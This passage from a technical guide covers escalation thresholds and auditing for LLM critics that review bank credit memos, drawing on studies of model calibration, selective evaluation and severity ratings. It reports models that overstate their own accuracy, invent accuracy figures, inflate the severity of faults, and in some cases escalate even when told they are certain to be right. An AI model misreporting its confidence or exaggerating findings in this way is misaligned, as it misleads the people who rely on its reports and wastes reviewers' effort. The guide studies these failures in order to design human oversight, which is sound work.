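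Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, apply the rule to emergency medicine. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a patient should go to the emergency department whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1 in 11. The threshold is 1 in 11 rather than 1 in 10 because they assume a justified referral does no harm, whereas the bank pays for its review even when the review finds a problem.

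A false alarm can also do harm beyond the cost of checking it. It may delay a sound loan, or lead the analyst to replace a correct figure. If that harm costs *d*, escalation pays when:

r > (c + d) / (L + d)

This rearranges the rule that Trębacz and colleagues state for code review to solve for the probability. If *d* is $200, the threshold for the $10,000 fault rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

Thresholds this low are hard for a critic to apply, because it has to tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance. A bank would need hundreds of findings stated at 1% to learn whether about 1% of them are real. Lowering *c* is often better. Searching the notes of the accounts for guarantees and dividing operating profit by interest both take almost no effort.

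### How eight models decide

To find out what models do in practice, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight of them decisions that people had already made. The models had to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check. The recorded human decision counted as the right answer.

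Each test had two turns. In the first, the LLM read the case and a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then gave a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a person. The hint indicated roughly how accurate a prediction would be, so the researchers could plot how often the LLM escalated at each level of accuracy.

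They fitted a straight line to each model's results to find what they call its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below shows how many reviews an error would have to equal in cost for that threshold to be right under the break-even rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
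| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No cost would |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No cost would |

A threshold over 100% means that, if the line holds, the model would usually escalate even when told it was certain to be right. The other thresholds are not right or wrong in themselves, because the prompt didn't mention costs, but the differences between them matter when changing models. The thresholds for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 points even though the models are from the same family, so a bank that swapped one for the other could see its escalations fall sharply without having changed any policy. Size didn't predict caution either, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller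 one, while the larger GPT model was less cautious. A single threshold also simplifies some of the results, because several models did not escalate steadily less as accuracy rose.

The researchers then removed the hint. If a model escalates 30% of the time both without a hint and when told it is 85% accurate, its estimate of its own accuracy is presumably about 85%. By this method, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

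GPT-5-mini was poorly calibrated on some groups of cases, even though its average self-estimate (80%) was close to its accuracy (78%). It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. Overconfident models also didn't tend to have low thresholds. Mixtral gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated more than almost any other model.

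The 66% is a weaker result than it looks, because the method infers each model's confidence from its behaviour and no model stated it directly. This assumes that a hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. If the mere presence of a statistic also makes a model more or less willing to act, the inferred confidence is wrong.

### Teaching a model the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the threshold at 75%. They also tried letting the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the rule.

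| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither extra reasoning nor a stated cost did much alone. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, and Qwen made little use of the stated cost without extra reasoning. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so those figures are less precise.

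Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that subtract the accuracy given in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice 98% to 100% of the time. This held at cost ratios from 2 to 50, across different wordings of the costs, and on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

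But the model relied on being given the accuracy. Without the hint, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. It still followed the procedure and got the arithmetic right, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well it did, because when an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and any made-up figure in that range leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the accuracy matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

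### Whether models follow the costs they are given

Results differ in other experiments on how far a prompt can change a model's caution. The models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly ever declined to answer, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found the same with 11 frontier models of the time, which typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions at penalties from 1 to 100. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training that gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same reward of zero, so that guessing never lowers the reward.

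Changing the reward changes the behaviour. After a small Qwen model was trained on mathematics problems with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it declined 34% of the problems and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. Each penalty needed its own trained model. A single model that took the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it, so a bank whose costs vary from loan to loan couldn't rely on this method alone.

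Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) present the opposing evidence in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, and the model switched between abstaining and answering at about 77% confidence. To test causation, they altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B, to make it more or less confident. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the least confident setting to 7.0% at the most confident.

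GPT-4o abstained on 566 questions and made about 229 fewer errors than when it had to answer every question. If every question it abstained on went to a reviewer who was always right, abstaining would be better than answering everything only if preventing an error were worth more than about 2.5 reviews.

Yamin and colleagues also found that capable models respond to stated costs in the triage experiment, where each model recommended for or against emergency care. GPT-5.4 followed the requested cost ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but by less than the prompt specified, and GPT-5-mini hardly adjusted unless it could reason first.

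The way each test presents the choice probably explains part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues encouraged GPT-4o to abstain by warning it that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. The penalty tests gave the model a number, and it had to work out the implications. Referring a patient is also ordinary advice, whereas "I don't know" leaves a question unanswered. None of these experiments separates the explanations. Wording clearly matters, though, since the instruction that made GPT-4o abstain below a given confidence had almost no effect on Gemma until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases. A bank that wants its critic to escalate should test several wordings, including one that lists "refer to a credit officer" as a normal verdict beside "sound" and "flawed".

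### What carries over to critiques

None of these experiments tests a critic's findings, and the near-perfect result from fine-tuning is the least likely to carry over to them. The fine-tuned model learned one line of arithmetic, which software already does without mistakes. The hard part is obtaining the accuracy figure, and no statistical model supplies one for a claim that a memo has miscalculated interest cover.

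A bank can get a substitute figure by recalibrating the critic's stated confidence on its labelled test set. The software can then apply the threshold to that figure, or the prompt can include it. Some evidence suggests that including it in the prompt helps. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes four medical tasks in which models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer. The researchers worked out which costs best explained each model's choices. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, those costs explained 75% of its decisions at first, and all of them once the prompt repeated the model's earlier probability estimate. Those decisions can still be bad if the estimate is wrong.

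The loan and booking tasks were also simpler than a critique. Each had one yes-or-no answer, whereas a critique may contain five findings with different chances of being real and very different consequences. The recorded human decision was also correct by definition, so escalating could never produce a mistake, but in practice a bank has to estimate *q*.

People also disagree about how bad an error is. Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably want different trade-offs. Asking a model doesn't settle the question. Lei and colleagues had 25 people and several LLM judges rank 1,500 questions by how much harm a wrong answer would do. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, which is decent agreement about order but doesn't measure how much harm any error would do. When Lei and colleagues told four models to weigh the risk of each question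 before answering, the results were uneven, and for three of the four a plain reminder that they could refuse worked better.

Asking a model what costs it is using works even worse. In the medical tasks, models' self-reported cost ratios matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions.

A bank can at least check whether a disagreement about costs matters. Suppose a review costs $50, and the lending team puts the cost of a wrong decision at $500 while the risk team puts it at $5,000. The lending team would escalate any verdict less than 90% likely to be right, and the risk team any verdict less than 99% likely, so they disagree only about verdicts between 90% and 99%. If few cases fall in that range, the disagreement matters little. But many models state 95% confidence in nearly everything, and with such a critic the teams would disagree about almost every memo until someone recalibrated the critic.

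Leaving the costs out is the worst option. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on decisions where half the prompts lacked a cost that the decision depended on. With a plain prompt, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, only 11% to 43% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. The overall results were best when one model checked that all the costs were there and another made the decision. A bank can do this check with a required field on a form, so that no critic decides whether to escalate a type of fault until somebody has entered the cost of missing it.

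## Setting a confidence threshold that holds on new cases

The break-even rule gives the probability of being right above which settling a verdict costs a bank less than escalating it, but the bank has only the critic's stated confidence. Suppose the bank wants at most 10% of its settled verdicts to be wrong. Settling every verdict with a stated confidence of 90% or more will achieve this only if the critic is well calibrated, and most critics are overconfident.

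*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this policy with GPT-4 judging which of two summaries people would prefer. The target was agreement with people on at least 90% of the cases GPT-4 settled. The policy met that target in only 42.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

Their alternative, called selective evaluation, uses confidence only to rank the cases, and finds the threshold from labelled examples. For a critic, the procedure is:

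1. Label a random sample of cases from the real workload.
2. Run the critic on them, with the prompt it will use in practice. For each candidate threshold, count the verdicts it would settle and how many of those are wrong.
3. Calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given those counts.
4. Start at the strictest threshold and move down, stopping at the first one whose plausible error rate exceeds the limit. Keep the last one that passed.
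5. Freeze that threshold and test it on fresh cases.

### Bounding the error rate

Suppose the critic settles 20 labelled cases above some confidence threshold and gets them all right. A critic with a true error rate of 10% would do that 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the record is weak evidence that the rate is below 10%. With 22 cases, the chance falls to 9.8%. Showing with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 10% therefore requires at least 22 settled cases without an error.

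The same reasoning works when there are errors. If the critic settles *m* labelled cases and gets *w* of them wrong, the upper bound is the largest error rate *R* for which:

probability of *w* or fewer errors in *m* cases, if the true rate is *R* ≥ 1 − certainty

This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 90% certainty, showing that the error rate is at most 10% takes this many settled cases:

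| Errors among the settled cases | Cases needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0% |
| 1 | 38 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 52 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 65 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 91 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 152 | 6.6% |

The observed rate has to be well below 10%, although the required gap narrows as the sample grows. The counts also assume that the cases are independent. Ten findings from one memo may all depend on the same misreading of the accounts, so 200 findings from 20 memos provide much less evidence than 200 findings from 200 memos.

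### Searching for the threshold

Suppose the bank labels 200 of its critic's verdicts and wants 90% certainty that at most 10% of settled verdicts are wrong:

| Settle if stated confidence is at least | Settled | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| 97% | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | Pass |
| 95% | 130 | 8 | 6.2% | 9.8% | Pass |
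| 92% | 155 | 14 | 9.0% | 12.7% | Fail |
| 90% | 180 | 22 | 12.2% | – | Not tested |

The bank should set the threshold at 95%, which gives a coverage (the share of cases settled without escalation) of 65%. If it had taken the critic's confidence at face value, it would have set the threshold at 90%, where 12.2% of the settled verdicts were wrong. If it had chosen the lowest threshold with an observed error rate under 10%, it would have set it at 92%. This second rule uses the labels, but it favours thresholds whose error rates were low in the sample by chance. When Jung and colleagues applied it to GPT-4, the judge met the 90% target in only 47.5% of runs.

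Testing many thresholds creates a similar problem, because each test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. The usual correction divides the permitted risk among the tests. With 20 thresholds, each would need 99.5% certainty, and a threshold with no errors would need 51 cases to pass instead of 22.

Moving down the thresholds in a fixed order (fixed-sequence testing) avoids this problem. The search can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The bank has to choose the thresholds and their order before it looks at the errors. The first threshold must also leave at least 22 settled cases, or the search will fail immediately even if those cases contain no errors.

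Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, show how much the usual correction can reduce coverage. Their system has two thresholds, so it searches a large grid of pairs. With a 20% error limit, correcting for every pair reduced coverage from 82% to 5% on one set of questions and from 74% to 30% on another. They used the uncorrected search in their main experiments, where the average error rate stayed at or below the limit. The binomial bound does not guarantee that result, because it applies to a pair fixed in advance, not to the best pair found by searching many.

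### What "Trust or Escalate" promised and delivered

*Trust or Escalate* lets the user choose a target, such as 90% agreement with people on settled cases, and a certainty, such as 90%. If the labelled cases and the new ones come from the same source, the procedure is guaranteed to choose a threshold that meets the target with at least that certainty. The guarantee does not cover any single case, and at 90% certainty up to one threshold in ten will miss the target.

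Jung and colleagues used 500 labelled cases and three judges, which are now old: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each case went first to the cheapest judge, then moved up whenever a judge was not confident enough. If GPT-4 was also unsure, nobody settled the case. The results for a 90% agreement target were:

| Policy | Cases settled | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 settles everything | 100% | 0% |
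| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, thresholds from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Weaker judges settled more than half of the cases in the last row. Each judge needs its own threshold, tested on the cases that earlier judges left unsettled. To keep the overall risk at 10%, the procedure allows each of the three judges a third of that risk, so a judge that makes no errors needs at least 33 test cases instead of 22.

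The cases the judges left unsettled were also harder for people. In a separate sample of chatbot answers, an average of 90.2% of human raters agreed with the majority on settled cases, compared with 81.5% on unsettled ones. This is another reason to measure credit officers' accuracy on escalated cases.

### Simulated Annotators

The procedure works with any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves few cases settled. Jung and colleagues therefore designed one called Simulated Annotators. They show the judge a few cases labelled by one person and ask it to predict that person's choice on the new case. They repeat this with examples from other people, usually five in all, and average the probabilities the judge gives to each option:

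Confidence = highest average probability of any option

Confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. On a set of chatbot answers, this method reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

The improvement may not come from simulating people. When Jung and colleagues put random labels on the examples, GPT-4's calibration error still fell to 0.113 and its AUROC still rose to 0.705. Most of the benefit on that set seems to come from averaging over several prompts. A bank could get much of that benefit without collecting decisions from five credit officers, though it would still need a model that exposes its label probabilities.

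### A retest with newer judges

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer open models, four datasets and a target of 85% agreement. With Simulated Annotators, the procedure should have met the target in at least 90% of runs. It reached that rate in only two of eight combinations of judges and data. In the other six, it met the target in 37.0% to 74.0% of runs.

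They blame the ranking, because in some of their tests agreement with people did not rise steadily with confidence. They trained a small network to rank the cases better, using about 3,000 extra examples for each dataset. This raised the success rate in all eight combinations, but only two reached 90%.

A bad ranking does not fully explain the shortfall. In theory, it should make the search stop early and settle fewer cases without breaking the guarantee, because a bad threshold would still pass only by luck. Some of the failures may be noise in the test data. A threshold with a true agreement rate of 86% can easily measure 84% in a finite sample, which the study would count as a failure. Whatever the cause, a bank has good reason to test its threshold on fresh cases rather than rely on the theorem alone.

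Rankings can also become unreliable when a judge chooses among more than two options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses this by first narrowing the options to a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer. The judge then picks from the shortlist or abstains.

### A cheap judge backed by GPT-6

Li and colleagues provide the best recent test of a frozen threshold. They used 96 labelled pairs of answers to set a threshold of 0.90 for their cheap judge, Jev. At that threshold, Jev passed 31% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6. The two judges together scored 0.9 points higher than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

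Those averages conceal a large difference between easy and hard material. The first two rows below divide the 1,610 pairs by benchmark, and the last two come from a later live test on new workloads:

| Test pairs | Threshold | Escalated | Accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,340 from RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences | 0.90 | 25% | +1.3 points | 27% |
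| 270 from JudgeBench, difficult correctness | 0.90 | 65% | −0.7 points | 67% |
| 400 from PPE, correctness | 0.95 | 68% | No difference | 69% |
| 170 from another part of JudgeBench | 0.99 | 89% | No difference | 91% |

In the live test, Jev alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs and GPT-6 on 90.2%. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy by escalating 74% of the pairs, saving only a quarter of the cost. A sound procedure should escalate most pairs when the first judge is weak. With the old threshold of 0.90, the system would have escalated 60% and lost half a percentage point of accuracy, which some users might prefer.

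### Choosing by a lower bound

For the live test, Li and colleagues labelled 100 pairs from each workload and allowed a loss of at most two points of accuracy against GPT-6. They scored each labelled pair +1 if only the combined system was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right, and 0 otherwise. A threshold passed if:

average score − 1.645 × standard deviation / √(number of pairs) ≥ −0.02

On the PPE sample, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points on average. That average alone would have passed, but the lower bound was −4.3 points, so the threshold was raised to 0.95, which lost nothing.

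Li and colleagues then simulated the choice of a threshold 2,000 times. With 96 labels, choosing by the average lost more than two points on the remaining pairs in 44% of trials, and choosing by the lower bound did so in 5.2%. Using a separate threshold for each benchmark cut this to 0.6%. Choosing by the average still failed in 50% of trials with 384 labels, because the chosen thresholds still used up the whole tolerance. The simulation drew all its cases from one pool, so the risk on a new workload is probably higher.

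The lower bound is also weaker than the exact binomial bound. If no labelled pair shows a loss or a gain, the standard deviation is zero and the formula treats the loss as zero. After 100 pairs without a loss, the binomial bound still allows losses on up to 3% of cases at 95% certainty.

Jung and colleagues' method limits disagreement with human labels, whereas Li and colleagues' method limits the accuracy lost by not sending every pair to GPT-6. In the live test, the combined system met Li and colleagues' limit exactly and was still wrong on about 10% of pairs. A bank that needs to limit wrong loan decisions should use Jung and colleagues' method, with labels that credit officers have checked.

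### Where confidence stops being useful

A threshold can catch only the errors that a model is unsure about. Jev's confidence was less informative on misleading pairs, where the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Its AUROC was 0.76 on these pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs written in the same style. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.90, 7.9% of its verdicts on misleading pairs were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate. Matching GPT-6 on the misleading pairs required a threshold of 0.99 and escalating 76% of them. A judge of critiques may have the same problem with false findings that come with long, detailed rationales.

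On 200 general chatbot responses with no reference text to check against, Jev was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91. The AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold would have helped. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were also near chance and just as confident. Confidence may also be uninformative for complaints that no evidence can settle, such as the one about the ferry company's management. A bank should therefore send important complaints of this kind to a person, whatever the critic's confidence.

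### Settling more cases under the same limit

More labels let a judge settle more questions without escalating them, with diminishing returns. Badshah and colleagues varied the number of labels for a small judge that checked answers to difficult trivia questions, with an error limit of 15%. The judge settled 25% of the questions with 200 labels, 41% with 500, 49% with 1,000 and 53% with 1,500. Its average error rate stayed within the limit for every number of labels, so having fewer labels led to more escalations rather than more errors.

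Better labels also help, because the procedure counts a wrong label as the judge's error. On another set of questions, a judge held to the same limit could settle 56% of cases when a language model decided whether each answer matched the reference. When the labels required exact wording, correct paraphrases were marked wrong and the judge could settle no cases.

A third option is to let the judge look for evidence before it escalates. Badshah and colleagues' judge first answers from memory. If it is unsure, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains only if it is still unsure. With a 20% error limit on the difficult questions, coverage rose from 5% to 74%. They attribute the gain to the retrieved evidence, and asking the judge to review its own verdict raised coverage only to 7%. But in one of their controls, the search prompt with no search results in it raised coverage to 57%,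 so much of the gain may come from the prompt. A bank can run the same control before it pays for a search of the accounts on every uncertain memo.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits errors among settled cases but not needless escalations, so a critic that escalates every memo always satisfies it. In the bank's sample of 200, the 95% threshold escalates 70 verdicts. If 23 of those are wrong, the other 47 are correct. Whether escalating those 47 was justified depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a wrong verdict does, and the procedure doesn't account for either.

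The limit is also an average, whereas the break-even rule applies to each case. The 30 verdicts stated at 95% or 96% passed as part of a larger group, but 4 of them (13%) were wrong. If a wrong decision costs as much as ten reviews, settling these verdicts costs as much as 40 reviews and escalating them costs 30, so the bank should escalate them even though the guarantee allows it to settle them. If a wrong decision costs only three reviews, the bank should settle them, along with the 25 verdicts between 92% and 95%, of which 6 were wrong. A bank should work out its break-even point first, then check the error rate just above its threshold as well as the overall rate.

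A more serious problem is that when few memos are flawed, a critic can meet the error limit without catching any of them. Suppose 10 of 200 settled cases are flawed memos and a critic calls all 200 memos "sound" with 99% confidence. Its error rate is 5%, well within a 10% limit, but it has missed every flawed memo. For "sound" verdicts, the limit has to be well below the share of memos that are flawed. Showing an error rate of at most 1% with 90% certainty takes 230 settled cases with no errors.

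Nor does the limit count errors that both the critic and the people who label the sample overlook.

### When to set the threshold again

The guarantee applies only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues state that a change in the task, the model under review or the judge requires a new calibration. A bank would therefore need to recalibrate if it changed the analyst model, the critic or the prompt, or if its mix of loans changed.

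A threshold can still work when the chatbots being judged change but the kind of question and the judges stay the same. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The procedure still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at an 85% target was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in their main test. A change of workload can matter far more. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Jev needed to escalate no cases on RewardBench but 90% of cases on JudgeBench.

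The bank can check whether a fixed threshold still holds by labelling new settled cases. With a 10% error limit and 100 labelled cases, five or fewer errors confirm with 90% certainty that the threshold meets the limit. Sixteen or more are strong evidence that it doesn't, since a true error rate of 10% would produce that many only 4% of the time. Six to 15 errors are inconclusive. Even a threshold with a true error rate of 6% would give an inconclusive result more than half the time, so the bank will often need to label more than 100 cases. If the bank replaces the critic, it can escalate every case until it has enough labels to set a new threshold.

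## Auditing escalations for accuracy, severity and missed cases

A threshold that works on average can still send the wrong cases to a credit officer, so a bank should also audit individual escalations. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Is the alleged fault real?
2. Does the evidence support the severity that the critic claims?
3. When the critic has stated this much confidence before, how often was it right?
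4. Did the case cross the break-even point?

The auditor answers these questions from the evidence available when the critic escalated, so that a lucky or unlucky outcome doesn't determine the answers. When the critic escalates out of doubt, it isn't alleging a fault, so only the last two questions apply.

### An unexplained assumption becomes a "critical error"

Suppose the ferry memo assumes, without explanation, that fuel will cost the company €12 million next year, the same as this year. The critic reports as a "critical error" that the forecast is false and that the company will breach the bank's minimum interest cover. It states 92% confidence, and the case goes to the bank's credit committee.

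The fuel complaint claims both that the memo leaves its assumption unexplained and that the assumption is false. Reading the memo confirms the first claim, but the critic offers no evidence for the second. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, build this distinction into a system for checking mathematical proofs. One step proposes errors, and another labels each of them not real, minor or substantial. Under the labelling instructions, a missing explanation proves at most a gap, not that the conclusion is false. The fuel complaint therefore establishes only a gap in the memo's explanation.

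Its severity depends on how much fuel costs would have to rise to cause a breach. Interest is €3.0 million, so cover falls below 2.5 only if operating profit falls below €7.5 million, which is €2.1 million less than this year. If nothing else changed, fuel costs would have to rise by 17.5%. That could happen, but suppose the company has already fixed the price of 80% of next year's fuel, as disclosed in a note to the accounts. The remaining 20% costs €2.4 million, and its price would have to rise by 87.5% to cause a breach. The evidence supports asking the analyst to add a sentence, but not stopping the loan.

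*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) separates critical errors, which break the logic of a proof, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks enough support. When the critic finds a gap, it treats the step as true and checks the rest of the proof. Huang and Yang noticed that the errors it called critical were not always critical, although nearly all needed some revision. They didn't measure how often the critic overstated an error's severity. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also separates gaps that need a substantial new argument from routine steps that an expert would skip.

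The severity of an error also depends on the standard applied. Nie and colleagues treat a missing nontrivial argument as substantial in an olympiad proof but usually as minor in a research-level proof, where they accept an expert's outline. A bank should write down its own standard before the audit. For example, it might count an unexplained assumption as critical only if a plausible change in that assumption would reverse the recommendation.

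The auditor next compares the critic's stated 92% confidence with its record. Suppose the critic has called 100 earlier faults critical with 90% to 95% confidence, and 81 of them were real but only 38 were critical. The auditor compares the 92% with the 38%, because the case went to the committee on the claim that the fault was critical.

Suppose a committee review costs $400 and catching a critical fault saves $10,000, so the break-even probability is 4%. The 38% probability from the critic's record would easily justify escalation if the bank had nothing else to go on, but it also had the accounts. Suppose it has followed up 500 complaints where checking the source showed that only an explanation was missing, and 5 of them proved critical. That puts the probability at about 1% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 2.3%), so a $400 review would save $100 on average. The escalation was unjustified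 because a few minutes with the accounts would have shown that the review wasn't worth the cost. If the accounts had contained nothing about fuel prices, the same complaint would have been worth escalating.

### Severity inflation

A critic can report mostly real faults and still exaggerate the severity of many. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in open-source software by the model Claude Mythos Preview. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Of the other 658, 493 were real flaws rated too severely and 165 were false findings. Auditors who checked only whether each flaw was real would have missed three-quarters of the wrong ratings.

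The share of real findings is in dispute. A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) showed that outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of 6,376 findings by 2 November. VulnCheck, a security company, questioned an earlier figure of 91.4%, partly because five findings reported in the program curl yielded only one confirmed vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but Anthropic and VulnCheck may also be counting different things, since Anthropic's total includes real bugs that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix. A bank should likewise specify who has to confirm a finding and what they must confirm it to be, such as a real bug or a vulnerability.

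Real mistakes in a paper don't always invalidate its conclusion. Nie and colleagues ran their system on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found nontrivial mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions all still held after the corrections.

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) looked for the causes of inflated severity scores. They had eight LLMs score the severity of 240 software vulnerability reports from 0 to 10, and compared the results with scores that vendors and reporters had agreed on. Depending on the model and prompt, the LLMs overrated between 45% and 91% of the reports. The lower figure is weak evidence of inflation, because a critic that overrates and underrates equally often could also overrate nearly half. The 25 low-severity reports provide stronger evidence. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised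 more than one of them as low-severity.

Feng and colleagues then read the models' reasoning on four reports and found that the models treated possible harm as actual harm, assumed the worst when information was missing, and took severe damage as a sign that an attack had crossed a security boundary. A low rating is harder to support than a high one because it requires evidence that nothing worse is possible, which a report rarely provides. The fuel complaint contains the same error, because it treats a breach as certain when the price is unknown.

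Most of the models were old, but Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar unsupported inference in a small follow-up. One report showed that a user's email address could be changed without a password. Opus inferred that an attacker could take over the whole account, which the reporter had not claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers put the observed effect, the claimed consequences and the unknown facts in separate fields, Opus scored it 4.2. The two published scores for this flaw were 3.5 and 8.1, so it isn't clear which of Opus's scores was better. A bank can still use the same fields, and let a claimed consequence raise the severity only after someone has found evidence for it.

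Auditors should expect some disagreement about severity. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared two sets of labels for 18 faults, one set from a panel of LLMs. Cohen's kappa was 0.80 for the type of fault but only 0.46 for its severity.

### When serious faults are rare

Even a good critic raises mostly false alarms if serious faults are rare enough. Suppose a bank reviews 10,000 reports, of which 1% are seriously wrong. The critic catches 95% of the faulty reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A second check of each flag then keeps 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones.

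| | Seriously wrong | Not seriously wrong | Total | Share seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the critic | 95 | 495 | 590 | 16% |
| Kept by the second check | 85.5 | 49.5 | 135 | 63% |

Suppose 1% of reports are seriously wrong, and a critic flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Only 16% of its flags are right, because there are far more sound reports than seriously wrong ones. The same critic would be right in 68% of its flags if 10% of reports were seriously wrong, and in 2% if only 0.1% were. An audit should therefore never compare the precision of two critics without also comparing the share of seriously wrong reports each one reviewed.

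Odds make the effect of each step easier to see. Before any review, the odds that a report is seriously wrong are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 95/5, or 19, and surviving the second check multiplies them by 90/10, or 9:

1/99 × 19 × 9 = 1.73, which is a probability of 63%

The second check also throws out some real faults, so the share of seriously wrong reports that reach a person falls from 95% to 85.5%.

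The calculation assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the critic's. But judges often share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that the middle verdict of three LLM judges repeated 73 of another model's 84 confident errors (87%). A second check that kept false flags at that rate would raise precision only from 16% to 17%.

Asking a model to check a specific proposed error, rather than a whole proof, may still help when the same model proposed the error. Nie and colleagues used one model for both steps. At the same limit on wrongly rejected proofs, this method let through 46% fewer flawed proofs on average than repeated votes on whole proofs, though that result used thresholds chosen on the test data. In a smaller test with a threshold set on other proofs, the method rejected 45 of 58 flawed proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting on whole proofs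 could meet the same limit only by rejecting no proofs.

### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses LLM critics to flag possible faults in the tools' answers, such as factual errors, excessive praise or missed signs of distress. Analysts read the flags and decide whether to change a product. A separate system sends teachers urgent alerts about students' messages. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report that false alarms came to dominate the analysts' queue.

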